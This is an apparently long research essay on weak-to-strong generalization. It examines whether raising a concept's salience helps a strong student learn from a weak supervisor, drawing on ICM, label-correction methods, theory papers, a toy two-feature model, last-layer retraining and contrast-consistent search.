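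A direction from a small model can steer much larger ones. In *VERS* (2026), a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shortened the reasoning of larger Qwen3 models and reduced their expressions of doubt. It worked at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, although the researchers had to tune its strength separately for each model.

ConTrans applies its vectors to the large model only at inference, so it does not show whether they would help a student avoid learning the mistakes in weak labels. Dong and colleagues expect the method to work for preferences such as honesty and emotional tone, but perhaps not for abilities such as coding or reasoning. A direction might therefore lead a strong model to judge whether a program is safe without making it better at finding the flaws.

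## The case that the concept is already salient enough

Writing documents about a concept, testing prompts and extracting directions all take work, and some of these methods can backfire. They may also be unnecessary if pretraining has already made the intended concept salient, because ordinary training on weak labels might then be enough to elicit it. A developer could instead put the effort into using what the model already knows, for example by having it correct the labels.

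### Salience as a prior

EleutherAI's replication used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. PGR was positive on 21 of them. On the other four, every model scored almost perfectly, so there was no gap to recover. Training stopped at the point where the student agreed best with held-out weak labels, so getting this result did not require correct labels.

EleutherAI compares salience to a Bayesian prior, which is how plausible an explanation is before any data come in. The weak labels fit the supervisor's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but the truth has a higher prior in the student.

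Suppose a student starts out favouring "the labels track the reviewer's opinion" over "the labels track cheerful words" by a million to one, and each explanation gives a 90% chance to the label it predicts. Every sarcastic review that the supervisor marks as positive then favours cheerful words by 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1. After six such reviews, the evidence for cheerful words is 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1, so the student still favours opinion. After seven, it is about 4.8 million to 1, so the student favours cheerful words instead.

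A prior like this protects a student from a handful of consistent mistakes but not from thousands. Making it a thousand times stronger would protect against only about three more. Sarcastic reviews that the supervisor labels correctly are evidence for the intended concept, and real training is not exact Bayesian reasoning. Still, the example suggests why stopping early can matter more than a modest increase in salience.

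EleutherAI tried several ways to make the student rely more on its prior:

- Use the trained student to relabel its own training data, train a fresh copy on the new labels, then do this once more.
- Train probes on the original Llama model's activations to predict the weak labels, and use the probes' predictions in place of the student's.
- Train the student on the probes' labels instead of the supervisor's.
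- Drop the examples where a probe disagrees most with the weak label, usually 10% of the data.
- Add the confidence term from Burns and colleagues, which replaces half of each weak label with the student's own current answer.

None of these helped consistently. The methods that used probes did badly on many datasets but occasionally beat the ordinary student. The confidence term beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant.

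EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That would explain the results, but the experiments only made the student rely more on its existing representations. They did not add task text, documents or a concept direction, so they don't show whether raising a concept's salience would help. Most of the datasets come from the language benchmarks where naive training had worked best in 2023. EleutherAI also warns that larger models may behave differently, since Burns and colleagues found the confidence term much more effective with large students.

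### Finding the concept without labels

If a concept is salient enough, a model might not need weak labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) tested this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM uses a pretrained model to label a dataset, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

ICM looks for labels that fit together. It scores a whole set of labels at once:

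U = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which should happen when they all reflect a single concept. The weight α usually started at 50.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
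3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. If claim 2 is true, a model that has learned the concept of harmlessness will give a high probability to claim 4 being true as well, so "false, true, false, true" scores well. Suppose the model gives each of these labels a probability of 90% given the other three. The sum of the log probabilities is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42, and the score is about −21. If each probability were 50%, the score would be about −139.

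The rule against contradictions is simple and can be applied without knowing the right answers. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. Without the rule, ICM could get a high score by giving every example the same label. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues removed the rule on a dataset of chat replies, ICM almost always did this.

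Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the current labels. This can be an example that already has a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, switch to the consistent pair of labels with the best score.
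4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2.

On three tasks, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones:

| Task | Correct labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
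| Judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The maths results come from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and the TruthfulQA results from one with 70 billion. On TruthfulQA, the smaller model did moderately worse with ICM than with correct labels, so the method may need a capable model. On the chat-reply dataset, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels.

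The blog task is the closest to learning from weak labels. The annotators were right on only 53.8% of the training examples, and a model prompted with their labels did much worse than one that used ICM, which ignores those labels.

These results also suggest that there is more than one kind of salience. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked the Llama models for answers using a carefully optimised prompt, accuracy was about 60% on TruthfulQA and 48% on GSM8K. Measured by ease of prompting, the concepts were barely salient. ICM still recovered them, so it must depend on a different kind of salience, where the intended labels are the ones the model can most easily predict from each other.

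ICM's mistakes seem to do relatively little harm. Wen, Ankner and colleagues compared its labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better on every task, and the researchers suspect this is because those labels match the model's own understanding of the task. Burns and colleagues found that students copied systematic errors more readily than random ones, but those systematic errors came from outside the student, whereas ICM's errors come from the model itself and so may teach it little that is new.

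#### A reward model without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs of chat replies by using ICM with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. This assistant scored about the same on average as one whose reward model was trained on high-quality human labels. It was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

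The reward models differed more in accuracy. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. The human-label model scored 66% on two difficult test sets, where most of the other reward models were close to chance. It had learned something from good labels that ICM could not bring out.

#### The poems about the sun

To show where ICM fails, Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a preference that no model could guess. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as better. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

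"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" concludes that ICM can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the pretrained model. But a model of this size can surely tell whether a poem mentions the sun. ICM gave it no information about what the labels meant, so nothing connected the sun with quality. A few weak labels might have been enough to make the connection, though the paper did not test this.

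ICM could also settle on the wrong concept if that concept is more salient in the data than the intended one. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler alternatives to ICM and noted that all of their results assume that no common feature is more salient than the truth. In later stress tests, Canavan and colleagues found that accuracy falls when a common feature is more salient than the truth.

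#### Why coherent labels can be correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability the pretrained model assigns to the whole set. ICM's score is closely related, but it is based on predicting each label from all the others, while coherence uses only the labels before it.

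Judging answers together can change which ones are chosen. In one example, a model predicts which sauces someone has with burgers and with fries. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 35% to 30%. But the most coherent answer is mayonnaise with both, because that combination has a probability of 30% and no other exceeds 17.5%.

They then consider a method that balances coherence against accuracy on N correctly labelled examples. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy on the full set of questions is at least:

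1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = 2B + log₂ e

B is the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers using the pretrained model's predictions. Much like the description-length measure of salience, it is small when the model already gives the correct answers high probability. With N = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 80% if B is 100 bits, but only about 37% if B is 1,000 bits.

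This guarantee uses correct labels, so it doesn't apply directly to weak ones. Qiu and colleagues also prove that the best prior for a guarantee of this type is the one closest to the process that generated the data, which in practice means a pretrained model. They caution that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the best method, and they did not compare theirs with other ways of preventing overfitting.

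Pursuing coherence too far can also undo some of the gain in accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answer 100 maths questions repeatedly, using its answers to some questions as examples when it answered others. Its accuracy started at 24.9%. Over 40 rounds, individual runs peaked at 45.9% on average but ended at 35.6%. Identifying the peak would require knowing the correct answers. On separate questions, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%.

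### Using the student to correct the labels

A developer can use the student's own judgement to help decide which weak labels to believe, rather than trusting or ignoring them all. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found some of the best evidence for this in the study where AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods.

The supervisor in that study was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model without chat training. The four earlier methods that the researchers tuned by hand, with a PGR of at most 23%, were:

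- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the confident ones
- an unsupervised method based on the student's own answers
- training the student to write critiques that help the weak model judge

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

This counts against EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary training leaves little to elicit, at least for chat preferences, but it supports the broader case for using what is already salient. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 62% to 93%. These methods mostly change which weak labels the student trains on, or how much weight each label gets. None of them adds text about the task or describes what makes a reply good.

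One of these methods keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best match the structure of the student's activations, for instance because similar examples share a label. It reached 75%. EleutherAI had tried a similar idea without success, but removed far fewer examples and worked on different tasks. The agents' unlimited attempts at the test set may also explain some of the difference.

#### Combining two opinions

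The method that reached 78% on the chat data combines the weak labels with the untrained student's own judgements:

1. Ask the student which of two replies is better before it has had any training on the task. Use several prompts, show the replies in both orders, and record how strongly it prefers each reply.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example. Use its confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two agree.
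3. Combine both opinions into a new label with Bayes' rule.
4. Train the student on the new labels, use its improved predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and update the labels again.

For example, suppose the untrained student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better. The supervisor prefers B, and is right about 70% of such examples. The chance that A is better is then

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

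so the new label favours A. If the student had given A only a 55% chance, the result would be 34%, and the new label would still favour B. The method can therefore correct a mistake only when the student has a fairly strong opinion of its own.

That requirement may explain why the gains did not always carry over to other tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding, adjusting only the methods' settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 94% on maths and 47% on code, which was still twice as high as the best human-tuned method's. The other reached 75% on maths but worsened performance on code. It appears to be the method just described, because it relied heavily on the untrained student's judgements, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

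When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried combining opinions on production data with Claude Sonnet 4, the same problem limited the gain to half a point, which was within the noise. The pretrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked for its opinion in the wrong way, since they only had it choose "A" or "B" and never let it reason first. If so, the model may have had knowledge that the question did not bring out.

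### How much pretraining has to supply

Two theory papers from May 2026 work out what a student must have before it can learn from weak labels. Both represent a concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and an example's label depends on its position along that direction.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the inputs vary most along one direction and that pretraining finds this direction. It also assumes that the concept is hard to learn, with no simple linear or quadratic trend.

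Without pretraining, a student in this model starts from a random direction and fails even with correct labels. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.01 with the right one, where 1 is a perfect match. Training noise drowns out such a small signal.

With pretraining, the student can succeed under four conditions:

- The main direction in the inputs stands out enough for pretraining to find it.
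- That direction is close to the intended concept.
- The supervisor's bias is not too large.
- Each training step is small.

The student then starts inside a region around the correct direction where training pulls it closer on average. Yao and colleagues prove that it stays there with high probability, and that the limit on its expected squared distance from the correct direction falls towards

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

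The first term comes from noise; in it, δ sets the size of the training steps and G the size of the noise. In the second term, φ is the supervisor's bias and μ is the strength of the pull towards the correct direction. Doubling the bias quadruples the second term.

If pretraining matches the concept well enough to put the student in the region, a closer match doesn't change this limit. This supports the idea that once a concept is salient enough, better labels would help more than extra salience. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the student beats its supervisor, since the supervisor might be in the same region. The region also extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the correct direction in the calculated examples, though it reached about 50 degrees in simulations.

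#### Weak-to-strong learning during pretraining

Yao and colleagues also tested real models saved at different points in pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The tasks were to judge which replies were more helpful or more harmless.

Early checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their supervisors. Later checkpoints improved, then levelled off and fluctuated. If more pretraining kept making these concepts more useful for learning from weak labels, we would expect the improvement to continue. The plateau fits the idea that the concepts had become salient enough, though the supervisor's errors or the training method could also have limited performance.

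Students did better when a linear probe could find the concept more accurately in the pretrained model. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results, and it was a better predictor than how well the model predicted text. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because each student was itself a linear layer on top of a frozen model and so was very similar to a probe trained on weak labels. The result may not carry over to students whose internal weights can change.

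#### A rougher starting point

Awano and Suzuki require less from pretraining, because their student starts from a random direction within the right subspace. In a subspace of 100 dimensions, that direction typically has an overlap of about 0.1 with the correct direction. Yao and colleagues' guarantee requires an overlap above 0.99. Both results can be right because the papers make different assumptions about the concept and the training method. Awano and Suzuki, for example, transform the supervisor's scores before training on them, and assume the reward is the same for inputs at equal distances on either side of zero.

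Their student surpasses the supervisor by learning the task while keeping other abilities that the supervisor never had, not by doing the task itself better. In a simulation with two related tasks, training on weak labels brought neurons for the intended task to an overlap of about 0.95 with the right direction and left neurons for the other task where they were. With ordinary training on correct labels, the other task's neurons drifted towards the intended task's direction, reaching an overlap of about 0.8. The two kinds of training also used different inputs, so the difference can't be attributed to the weak labels alone.

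Awano and Suzuki apply their theory to generative fine-tuning. The relevance of the student's inputs to the task limits how accurately it can learn the concept, so training on task text could help by making those inputs more relevant. But this training might also pull neurons for other tasks towards this one, which would make the student more likely to forget those other tasks. If a concept is already salient enough, raising its salience further could therefore cause the model to lose some of its other abilities.

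## Do the gains come from higher salience?

Training on task text raised PGR in reward modelling, but it might have done so without making the intended concept more salient. Testing the salience explanation requires predictions that don't also follow from other explanations. A toy model with two features is enough to derive some.

### A toy model

Suppose a student's activations contain two independent features of each film review. The intended feature, c, is how much the writer liked the film. The error feature, e, is whatever misleads the supervisor, such as cheerful words that have nothing to do with the writer's opinion. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the weak label is a mixture of them:

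y = 0.8c + 0.6e

Each feature appears in the activations multiplied by a scale s, which stands for its salience. The student learns a weight w for each feature, so the feature's effect on the student's answer is a = sw, the learned coefficient. Because the features are independent, the average squared error splits into two parts:

loss = ½(a_c − 0.8)² + ½(a_e − 0.6)²

Let b be the feature's coefficient in the label, either 0.8 or 0.6. The slope of the loss with respect to w is s(a − b). Gradient descent moves w in the opposite direction, at a rate of s(b − a). Since a is s times w, it changes s times as fast:

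da/dt = s²(b − a)

The remaining distance, b − a, therefore shrinks exponentially. If training starts from zero, the coefficient at time t is

a = b(1 − exp(−s²t))

Time is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size, so 500 steps of size 0.001 give t = 0.5. The table shows what the student learns with different scales:

| Scale of c | Scale of e | Time | Learned c | Learned e | Ratio | Accuracy |
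|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.236 | 1.33 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.236 | 2.93 | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.519 | 1.33 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.519 | 0.61 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | Until it converges | 0.800 | 0.600 | 1.33 | 80% |

Accuracy is how often the student's answer has the same sign as c, assuming both features are normally distributed. The weak labels are right 80% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels would always be right. Doubling only the intended feature's scale therefore raises PGR from zero to about 49%.

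Doubling both scales makes the student learn faster but does not make it more accurate. Doubling only the error feature's scale makes the student worse than its supervisor. If salience works this way, a method has to raise the salience of the intended concept relative to its competitors, and task text could easily fail to do that.

Training also has to stop before the student fits its labels completely. With the intended scale doubled, the ratio is 5.33 at the start of training, 2.93 at t = 0.5 and 1.54 at t = 2, and it ends at 1.33. This partly matches the AG-News result, where task text helped BERT only if training stopped early. But in the toy model longer training only removes the gain, whereas it left BERT worse than it would have been without the text.

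The model may also explain why generative fine-tuning and early stopping had separate benefits in reward modelling. With equal scales, the ratio stays at 1.33 throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help. It helps only if the student learns the intended feature faster than the error.

#### Regularisation and salience

A penalty on large weights has much the same effect as stopping early. If the loss includes ½λw² for each weight, the student ends with a = bs²/(s² + λ), however long it trains. With λ = 2, doubling the intended concept's scale raises the ratio from 1.33 to 2.67.

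*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves a related result for linear models. If student and teacher both use an ordinary penalty, the student can beat the teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too small. But a student with a lighter penalty on the directions that matter for the task can beat even a teacher with the best possible ordinary penalty. Moniri and Hassani argue that better pretraining could give a student this advantage.

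The regularisation and salience explanations therefore overlap. In the toy model, the penalty determines how much of the label the student leaves unlearned, and the scales determine which part.

#### A test on real activations

Burns and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the toy model, using a language model's activations on a set of science questions. Their supervisors were linear classifiers that could use only some of the numbers in each activation. The students, also linear classifiers, could use more of the numbers, so they could copy their supervisors exactly. The students did not substantially outperform their supervisors.

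The researchers then added random errors to one supervisor's labels. Students trained on these labels reached about the supervisor's original accuracy. They apparently averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, as the toy model would predict for a student with no particular preference for the intended concept.

### What the toy model leaves out

The toy features contain no noise, so a student can make up for a small scale by learning a large weight. With noisy features, a large weight also amplifies the noise, and scale can matter even after training has finished. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derive this for linear networks whose training examples form clusters. In the simplest case, a cluster's own feature contributes this much to the trained network's output at the cluster's centre:

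πm² / (σ² + πm²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With π = 0.25 and σ² = 1, doubling m from 1 to 2 raises the contribution from 0.2 to 0.5. A method that makes a concept stand out more from noise could therefore still help even if the student trains to convergence.

Real networks are also nonlinear. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* trained networks on artificial data with two features and amplified one of them, much as the toy model changes s. Linear networks were relatively unaffected, but networks with a nonlinear layer relied too heavily on the amplified feature. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when the other feature predicted the labels better. Deeper networks were more biased toward the amplified feature. Relative salience may therefore matter more, and for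 longer, in a language model than the toy model suggests.

The toy model also keeps the features fixed, while fine-tuning can change them. Moniri and Hassani point out that most theories of weak-to-strong learning make the same simplification, although students improve more when training updates their features and not just a final linear layer. Finally, the intended feature and the error are independent in the toy model, but cheerful words and favourable opinions are not independent in real reviews.

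### How weak labels change the concept

If features can change, training on weak labels may itself make the intended concept easier to use. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes on some of their language tasks. They compared three ways of using correct labels:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a probe on the pretrained model's activations | 72% |
| Fine-tune the model on weak labels, then train a probe on its activations | 78% |
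| Fine-tune the whole model | 82% |

Both probes learned from correct labels, so the weak labels could affect the second probe only by changing the activations. Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the first probe and full fine-tuning, so it made the correct answers easier to read from the activations despite the errors in those labels.

The experiment doesn't show that the supervisor's errors became harder to read from the activations, because Burns and colleagues did not train a probe to predict them. The errors may have become clearer along with the answers. They also looked only at the last activations before the model's output. The pretrained model might already have represented the answers just as clearly in an earlier layer, in which case fine-tuning only carried them forward.

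The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the rest of the training. Fine-tuning exposed the model to the task's inputs, and that alone might have improved its activations. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on randomly shuffled labels would show how much of the six-point gain depended on the information in the weak labels.

#### Retraining the last layer

Burns and colleagues note that their result resembles earlier results on image classifiers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds in the training data have water behind them, so a classifier can use the background instead of the bird.

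In the most extreme version, every training image had a matching background. On test images with all combinations of bird and background, the classifier was right only 38.4% of the time on its worst combination. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 94%. A classifier trained without any backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first classifier had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but usually relied on the background instead.

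That classifier had started from ImageNet weights, so it could have learned something about birds during pretraining. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images made of two stacked pictures. The top half was an easy digit and the bottom half was a harder picture, and both matched the label in every training image. The networks relied entirely on the digit and misclassified every test image in the worst group, where the halves disagreed. In two of the experiment's three versions, a linear classifier trained on the networks' activations could still identify the bottom half well.

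These results suggest a simple remedy, which is to keep the network's features and retrain only its last layer on a small set of examples where the competing feature is no longer informative. This improved accuracy on the worst group in two image datasets and two text datasets:

| Dataset | Competing feature | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
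| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (contradictions between sentences) | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% |

For weak labels, this means a concept can be easy to read from a student's activations even when the student mostly gives its supervisor's answers. The remaining problem is to make the student use the concept. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that a leading method for training more robust classifiers also works mainly by giving existing features better weights in the last layer, rather than by learning better features. A probe that measures only how well a model represents a concept could miss this kind of improvement completely.

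#### When the labels are wrong

The labels in these image experiments were correct, so the type of bird fitted them at least as well as the misleading background did. When a weak supervisor makes systematic mistakes, the intended concept fits the labels less well than a concept that reproduces those mistakes.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, show why this matters. In their linear model, the label equals the intended feature plus noise, and the competing feature equals the label plus noise of its own. The best fit to the training data gives the intended feature this share of the weight:

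noise in the competing feature / (noise in the intended feature + noise in the competing feature)

If the noise variance is 0.1 for the intended feature and 0.4 for its competitor, the intended feature gets 80% of the weight. If the variances are swapped, it gets only 20%, and retraining the last layer can no longer fully recover it. In experiments with networks pretrained on ImageNet, further training improved the features when the intended one had less noise than its competitor, but made them worse than the pretrained features when it had more.

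The improvement from 72% to 78% may therefore depend on the kind of mistakes that small language models make. If a supervisor's labels followed cheerful words more closely than opinions, fine-tuning on them might make opinions harder to read.

Ye and colleagues suggest learning some features without labels first, then freezing them while the rest of the network trains. When the features were noisy, this improved accuracy by 4.5% over earlier methods. Generative fine-tuning has a similar first step, but the later training on weak labels can change what the model learned in it.

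Even with correct labels, retraining the last layer can't fully separate features that share the same neurons. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, coloured patches appeared only beside harmless lesions. Retraining raised accuracy on patch-free cancerous lesions from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on patch-free harmless lesions from 94% to 78%. Some neurons that the retrained layer relied on responded to the patch in photographs that had one and to the lesion in photographs that didn't.

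### Other explanations for the gains from text

In reward modelling, replies written by people or stronger models may have leaked information about which answers people prefer. If most of these replies are good, a student that has learned to predict them will assign good replies higher probability than bad ones. It could use this difference to correct its supervisor's errors without being told which replies people liked.

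The adjusted ceiling doesn't rule this out. The ceiling model trains on correct preferences, so it has less to gain from hints about what people prefer. The student has only weak labels, so it could gain more, which would raise PGR. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, but leave this to future work.

However, leakage can't explain all weak-to-strong learning. Burns and colleagues also used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two newer image models. These had been pretrained without labels, so pretraining could not have shown them correct classifications. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The students, which were linear probes on the newer models' activations, reached 60.7% and 64.2%, with PGRs of 58% and 42% respectively. This supports the idea that students can draw on concepts they already represent, but the experiment included no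 step to make those concepts more salient.

Another possibility is that training on text improves the student's features in general. In the toy model, this is like doubling both scales, which leaves PGR unchanged. In real training, however, a general improvement might help a student with poor labels more than a ceiling model that is already close to its limit. PGR would then rise even if the intended concept became no more salient relative to its competitors.

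The student may also have needed to adapt to the chat format, since it had no chat training. Without the generative step, it had to learn both how conversations work and which replies are better from the weak labels. *GRAM* offers some support for this explanation, because most of the benefit of its first stage came from text unrelated to the task.

The link that Yao and colleagues found between probe accuracy and students' results has a similar problem. Many other things improve during pretraining, including general language skills and familiarity with different formats, and a correlation across checkpoints can't show which improvement helped the students.

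### A decisive experiment

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving copies of the same pretrained model different text before training them all on the same weak labels. A supervisor whose mistakes follow a known feature, such as a preference for longer replies, would help because the experimenter could measure that feature directly.

| Text in the first stage | What it tests |
|---|---|
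| None | Baseline |
| Task text with replies from all sources | Whether the original gain replicates |
| Task text with replies only from models no stronger than the supervisor | Leakage |
| Conversations on unrelated subjects | Adapting to the format |
| Ordinary web text | General effects of further training |
| Conversations whose replies differ in length but not in quality | Whether a more salient competing feature does harm |

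Every text should have the same number of tokens, and each group needs its own strong ceiling with the same first stage. If the replies from weak models are all equally poor, they contain little variation in quality for the student to learn from. If the gain then disappeared in this group, it could be because the original replies leaked information or because the new ones failed to make quality salient.

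Measuring salience separately would help to tell these apart. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on how easy it is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the training data provides for it. A suitable probe has to change one feature while keeping the other the same:

- For quality, compare pairs in which the first reply is longer and better with pairs in which it is longer and worse.
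- For length, compare pairs in which the first reply is longer and worse with pairs in which it is shorter and worse.

The probes should measure description length as well as accuracy. In the toy model, a fully trained probe would read c perfectly at any scale, so accuracy alone would miss a change in scale. Description length also reflects how quickly the probe learns. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* used this method on four versions of a toxicity task. The ratio of the spurious feature's description length to the target's ranged from 0.29 to 3.42, with uncertainties of 13% to 20% across repeated runs. Small changes in relative salience would be hard to detect at that precision.

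*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes another safeguard, which is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels. If the probe does almost as well on these labels, it is probably memorising examples rather than reading a feature that the model represents.

The experimenter should probe for both features before the first stage, after it, and after training on the weak labels. Measuring only the intended feature could be misleading. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods meant to stop language models from relying on a biased feature can make that feature easier to extract.

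If the salience explanation is right, quality should become easier to extract relative to length after the first stage, and PGR should rise most in the students where this change is largest. The gain should come mostly from pairs that the supervisor gets wrong, and should shrink as the student fits the supervisor's labels more closely. The text that varies only in length should make students worse than the baseline. If unrelated conversations work as well as task text without changing the relative salience of quality, adaptation to the format would explain the gain better.

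A probe can also find information that a model doesn't use, so the experimenter should try to reverse the change. After the first stage, they would find the direction for quality in the activations and shrink the model's component along it to its original size throughout training on the weak labels. In the toy model, halving a doubled scale lowers the ratio from 2.93 back to 1.33. If real students keep their gain after the same treatment, and shrinking a random direction by a similar amount also makes no difference, the gain probably didn't come from the salience of quality along that direction.

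## Must the concept be known in advance?

Any method that raises a concept's salience needs some indication of which concept to raise. Without one, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) could not find the preference for poems about the sun. The methods differ in what someone has to supply in addition to the weak labels:

| Method | What someone must supply | Reliable judgements of individual cases |
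|---|---|---|
| Generative fine-tuning | Task inputs only | Not needed |
| Framing in the prompt | A name or short description of the concept | Not needed |
| Training on documents | A full description, preferably with worked cases | Needed for the worked cases |
| Steering towards the concept | Contrasting examples of the concept | Needed for clear cases |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted concept | Not needed |
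| Concept ablation and preventative steering | Contrasting examples of the unwanted concept | Needed for clear cases |
| Retraining the last layer | Correct labels where the two concepts disagree | Needed for hard cases |

A language model can sometimes write the contrasting examples from a description, as one did for the evil persona, so steering may require little more than naming the concept.

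The last column matters because naming a concept and recognising it are different skills. In the blog-post task used to test ICM, the annotators understood the question, but Wen and colleagues found that they were right on only 60% of 100 test examples. They could have written a prompt, but not a reliable set of labels. Conversely, a person may be able to pick the better of two chat replies without being able to say what makes it better, and so could supply labels but not a document.

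A supervisor who can name the concept but not judge it would have to rely mainly on prompts and documents. One who can do neither would need a method that finds the concept from the task inputs alone. Either way, the method may select a competing feature instead.

### Looking for truth without labels

The best-known attempt to find a concept from inputs alone is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns, the lead author of the weak-to-strong study, introduced with three other researchers in 2022. It looks for truth in a model's activations:

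1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for both texts. Normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that each group has the same average and spread. This stops a probe from simply detecting the last word.
3. Train a probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", while minimising this loss:

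(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when the probe is confident that one of the texts is false.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that nothing in this formula is specific to truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present and the opposite when it is absent. Both terms would then be zero, so a probe that gave the right answer to every question could not score better. The proof shows that such probes can exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In practice, the result depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

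They tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. Two simpler methods also separated the reviews by the added word, including principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the direction along which the pairs differ most.

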